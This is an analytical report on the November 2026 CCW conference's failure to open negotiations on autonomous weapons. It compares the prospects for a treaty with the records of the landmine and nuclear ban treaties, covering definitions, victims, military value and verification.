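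The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the report states that countries should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much, and nobody may transfer responsibility to a machine. The ICRC objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war and had failed to agree on any specific prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but did not reach the final text. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but thought it left the way open for negotiations.

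The Seventh Review Conference began on 16 November 2026. Most governments were not pressing for a ban at once, but for a decision to start negotiating. Their proposals differed in speed as well as in legal force, as the conference documents that 日本時事新聞 summarised show:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
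| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal at the conference | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American delegation argued that governments could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. By the middle of the week, 98 states had backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

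The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The experts must work by consensus and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which required them only to assemble the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

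The official record does not name the states that objected. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) had also named Russia the day before the talks ended. The most detailed account comes from an interested party, Fihn's Lex International. Its newsletter *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described a closed meeting in which the majority gave up one phrase after another. At about 2 a.m., the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, though it no longer had to be a treaty. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

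### The routes now open

The CCW talks will continue with two weeks of expert meetings in 2027, the first starting on 1 March, and a report to the members in 2028. Any one member can still prevent the report from recommending a treaty. Japan has favoured this forum because the countries with the most advanced technology belong to it. In 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones. On the day the conference ended, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate and again urged states to work quickly towards a treaty. It also said that the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

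A majority could try to get around the veto without leaving the convention. Under Article 8, any member may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to all states. In August, Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the November meeting failed. The convention has 128 members, so a majority is 65. The coalition counted 66 members among the states ready to negotiate on the experts' text, so there may be just enough votes, but some of those members might not vote to call a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. Article 8 also does not clearly remove the veto. It provides for new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could insist on consensus again.

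The General Assembly could give a mandate for negotiations by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The nuclear mandate drew 35 votes against in 2016, but the comparison makes the campaign's support look stronger than it is, because the 2026 text asked for negotiations inside the CCW, where the opponents could still block them. A government that voted for it has not promised to support a conference where it might be outvoted. More than 30 of the states that voted for the General Assembly's 1996 resolution on landmines had not signed the mine ban treaty a year later.

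The last possibility is an independent process like those for landmines and cluster munitions, which would need a government willing to host it and others willing to follow. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that, before the conference, Lex International had identified Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leading the push for negotiations. Afterwards, Løvold wrote that serious states would have to act elsewhere, and Fihn complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, but he said less about a remedy.

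Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. In August the coalition had declined to insist on any one of these routes. It said that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place, that one year would be enough to complete them, and that willing states should go ahead if others refused to take part.

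## What the two treaties changed and how autonomous weapons differ

Willing states could write a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States. Its value would depend on what the landmine and nuclear treaties achieved without the major powers, and on whether autonomous weapons are enough like mines or warheads for the same method to work.

### The landmine treaty's record

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2017 Horowitz and Macdonald estimated that around 50 million remained in stockpiles worldwide, half as many as in the 1990s. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres of land and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

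Some governments that never joined also showed restraint. *Follow up initiatives and challenges*, part of a European online course on non-proliferation, credits the stigma on landmines and cluster munitions with restraining the United States in important ways. It had suspended exports of antipersonnel mines before the treaty existed and kept to that policy for decades without joining, but in November 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

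The treaty has since lost members for the first time. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members. Lebanon then joined, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, which brought the total to 162. All five lie on or near Russia's border, and they cited the security situation in their region. Five departures are few, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But most of the remaining members do not expect an invasion, so they give up little by keeping the ban, while for the five that left it meant a real military sacrifice.

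Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. Instead, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. Ukraine has in effect taken the right to withdraw if attacked, which the negotiating states refused the United States in Oslo in 1997.

The ICBL's annual report, Landmine Monitor 2026, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About 84% were civilians. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, over 50% more than the year before, as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government.

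The total covers casualties from landmines of all types, cluster munition remnants and other explosives left over from war, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) linked the total to new use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines, but the figure is not limited to victims of those mines. It also covers casualties from explosives the treaty does not ban, such as mines meant for vehicles and unexploded shells.

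The count also depends on what researchers can find out. In June 2026 their provisional figure for Myanmar was 745, less than half the final one. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gave the worldwide total for 2024 as at least 6,279. The increase from 2024 was therefore about 10%, and better reporting may explain part of it. The total is still far below the 26,000 a year that campaigners cited in 1997, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the 1997 figure was an estimate rather than a count of recorded cases.

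Evidence of new use shows more directly whether the ban is holding. The Monitor found that Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had recently used antipersonnel mines, as had armed groups in a dozen countries. Of the five states, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Thailand has also accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their border in 2025, which Cambodia denies.

### The nuclear treaty's record

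The nuclear ban treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, UN General Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said at the treaty's first review conference (allAfrica, 2026). In 2017, 122 states voted for the text, so many of its supporters have still not taken on its obligations. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that the states that have not joined are all nine nuclear-armed states, the NATO countries, and Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. No member has had to give up a nuclear weapon to join. South Africa, which presided over the conference, dismantled its arsenal long before the treaty existed.

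The number of usable warheads is rising. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. The world total of 12,187 also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and is still declining, according to SIPRI. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

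The review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed the trust fund that would help pay for it. In the declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and called on all other states to join the treaty.

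In the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing. Although the association is sympathetic to the treaty, she said the treaty "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear-armed states to disarm and was not by itself an adequate response to nuclear dangers. She urged the treaty's members to press the United States, Russia and China directly for limits and cuts.

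### Whether a ban restrains states that stay outside

These records suggest that stigma works best on a government that has little need for the weapon and cares what its allies think. The United States fitted that description after 1997, since most of its NATO partners had banned mines. Russia and Myanmar do not fit it. The European course text adds that bans without the great powers emerged after the Cold War, when states felt relatively secure and the United States was dominant. Neither condition holds on Russia's borders now.

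*Advancing humanitarian disarmament in challenging times*, a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with campaigners, lists treaty withdrawals among the movement's problems. The campaigners said the movement had survived bad periods before, and Alicia Sanders-Zakre of ICAN recalled that breakthroughs often came "at the darkest times". This is a reason to keep campaigning, but it is not evidence that states outside the treaties will restrain themselves.

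The objection that a ban changes little unless the main possessors join applies more to the nuclear treaty than to the landmine treaty, because many states that joined the mine ban owned mines and destroyed them. Autonomous weapons are more like mines than nuclear weapons in this way. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while dozens of countries could build or buy drones that choose their own targets, and a treaty among willing states could bind some of those countries. The United States and Russia would stay outside it, however, and its members might then hesitate to give up weapons that those two countries keep.

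### Defining the weapon

In 2017, Horowitz and Macdonald argued that autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than mines because states did not agree on what they were, the weapons had no visible victims, and armed forces expected them to be valuable. In 2020, academic critics compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against mines and blinding lasers and concluded that it had copied them too closely. They advised the campaign to change its main argument, the design of its proposed treaty, and its plans for taking the issue out of the CCW.

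Unlike a mine, which is a particular kind of object, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a gun, and that an operator can use for some tasks and not others. Horowitz and Macdonald noted that a broad definition might cover guided munitions that find their targets after launch. Britain's definition at the time was much narrower, covering only systems with advanced cognitive abilities. Requiring "meaningful human control" shifted the dispute to what "meaningful" meant. Horowitz and Macdonald argued that states had agreed to ban mines before agreeing on a definition, but that a category as broad as autonomous weapons would need a definition first.

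Campaigners replied by defining the weapon by what it does, as the American military and the ICRC do. They accept that this definition is broad, and the two-tier approach divides what it covers. The academic critics recommended adding a duty to keep human control to the law of war, so that states would not need to list forbidden machines. Sauer is not a neutral observer, since he belongs to a scientists' group that co-founded Stop Killer Robots. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he thinks such a binding duty is hard to achieve in the CCW but feasible.

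The objection that autonomous weapons are too hard to define has weakened since 2017. The experts' text of September 2026 contains limits on targets, duration and area that a commander could apply to many different weapons, so states could draft rules without agreeing on every borderline case. But they could not agree on which weapons to prohibit, and a ban must still specify what it covers. The landmine and nuclear treaties offer little guidance on this, because mines and nuclear warheads are both easy to recognise.

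### The mine as an autonomous weapon

The antipersonnel mine shows how hard it is to draw that boundary. The ICRC defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers an attack on whatever matches a general target profile. Read literally, this definition covers mines. A mine's sensor may be a pressure plate, its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off, and nobody makes a further decision before it explodes.

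Specialists commonly count the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, as fully autonomous. Like a mine, it responds to a signal that its designers chose in advance, so it is hard to argue that a mine selects nothing just because the victim steps on it. The Harpy has a more elaborate trigger and can move, but a treaty that drew the line at complexity would encourage governments to describe their own weapons as simple. The ICRC faced a similar problem in 1996, when it objected to the words "primarily designed" in the CCW's definition of an antipersonnel mine.

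A treaty on autonomous weapons could exclude mines, since other treaties cover them, but those treaties offer a useful model because they already divide sensor-triggered weapons by target. The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines aimed at people but permits antivehicle mines, which also fire without a human decision, and a CCW protocol regulates their use. Stop Killer Robots wants a similar division for autonomous weapons. The main objection to antipersonnel mines was that they stay armed for years in places where civilians walk. This suggests that a weapon's target, where it operates and how long it stays active matter at least as much as whether a person makes the final decision.

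### Victims and the blinding laser precedent

Photographs of people maimed by mines shamed governments, and casualty figures supported the claim that mines broke the law of war. In 2017 campaigners against autonomous weapons had no such photographs or figures. Horowitz and Macdonald added that these weapons might reduce civilian deaths in some cases, since machines do not get tired or seek revenge. Campaigners answered that an early ban was meant to prevent casualties, and that states had banned blinding lasers before armies widely deployed them.

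The ban on blinding lasers is a narrow precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Sweden and Switzerland took up the issue in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. The United States first opposed a ban, then led support for it. Delegates agreed to the ban without evidence from thousands of victims because anyone can imagine blindness and doctors had no treatment for the injury. An existing rule against causing unnecessary suffering gave the ban a legal basis.

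States also gave up very little. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain won a narrower ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous weapons are a much broader category, and they don't cause a distinctive type of injury as blinding lasers do.

Since 2023 journalists have reported drones in Ukraine that can find and attack targets without an operator, though many others only follow a target that a person has chosen. These reports undermine the claim, encouraged by the phrase "killer robot", that autonomous weapons are science fiction. But they have not given the campaign an equivalent of the landmine survivor, because a drone's explosive causes the same wounds whether a pilot or software chose the target, and the injured person usually cannot tell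 which. Here autonomous weapons are closer to nuclear weapons, where campaigners also relied on experts to describe future harm, although ICAN had the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as well.

The academic critics advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because better software may make this possible. They recommended arguing that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object and violates human dignity, which would still hold if the technology improved. But this argument has little force against a weapon that attacks missiles or empty vehicles, so it supports a ban on targeting people better than it supports a treaty covering all autonomous weapons.

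### Military value and the choice of forum

Horowitz and Macdonald thought military value might be the most important difference. By the 1990s, newer technology did most of what mines had done to protect borders and slow troops, except perhaps in Korea. Autonomous weapons might help defeat swarms of missiles, react faster than people can and keep working when radio links fail. A state that gave them up could be at a disadvantage to one that did not.

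Armies had also considered mines indispensable until campaigners and the ICRC challenged the evidence. Petrova, who studied the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions, disputes the realist view that states ban only militarily useless weapons. She argues that NGOs moved decisions about the use of force out of closed military circles and into public debate. The recent withdrawals support her. If Poland and Finland want the option of using mines again, the weapon they gave up was not useless. But the withdrawals also show that a government's view of a weapon can change when it expects to need it.

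The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case that autonomous weapons have military value. Both armies jam radio signals, so a drone that can complete an attack without its operator is immediately useful. In this respect autonomous weapons resemble nuclear weapons, whose owners fear giving up an advantage to a rival. But commanders have little use for an autonomous weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, so states could ban that kind without giving up much, as they did with blinding lasers.

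In 2020 the academic critics advised against leaving the CCW, because only 30 states then supported a ban and no influential government was leading them as Canada had on mines. They suggested challenging the custom of consensus from inside and seeking a majority vote. By November 2026, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, well over the third of all states that some scholars consider enough for a norm to spread quickly. Low support is therefore a much weaker reason to stay in the CCW than it was in 2020. The lack of a single leading government remains a problem, and CCW members have not yet tried a majority vote.

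### Checking compliance

An inspector can count mines in a depot and watch soldiers destroy them. Governments can also inspect missiles and warheads, and researchers outside government publish estimates of every nuclear arsenal. But an autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one. The difference may be a software setting that requires a person to approve each attack, and the drone's owner could turn that setting off after the inspector leaves.

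Humanitarian treaties have functioned with weak verification before. The laser protocol has no inspection system, and in practice Landmine Monitor does much of the checking on mines. Mines leave physical evidence, which helped its researchers report that Ukraine was breaking the ban. A crashed drone might contain its software, but the software would not necessarily show who or what had chosen the drone's last target. Armies could record each human approval, but the government under suspicion would usually hold those records.

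A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than either the landmine or the nuclear weapons treaty. States could tolerate some cheating, as they can with mines, because a few hidden drones would matter far less than a few hidden nuclear warheads. But a software update could make a whole fleet of drones autonomous at once, while a government that has destroyed its mines would have to build or buy new ones.
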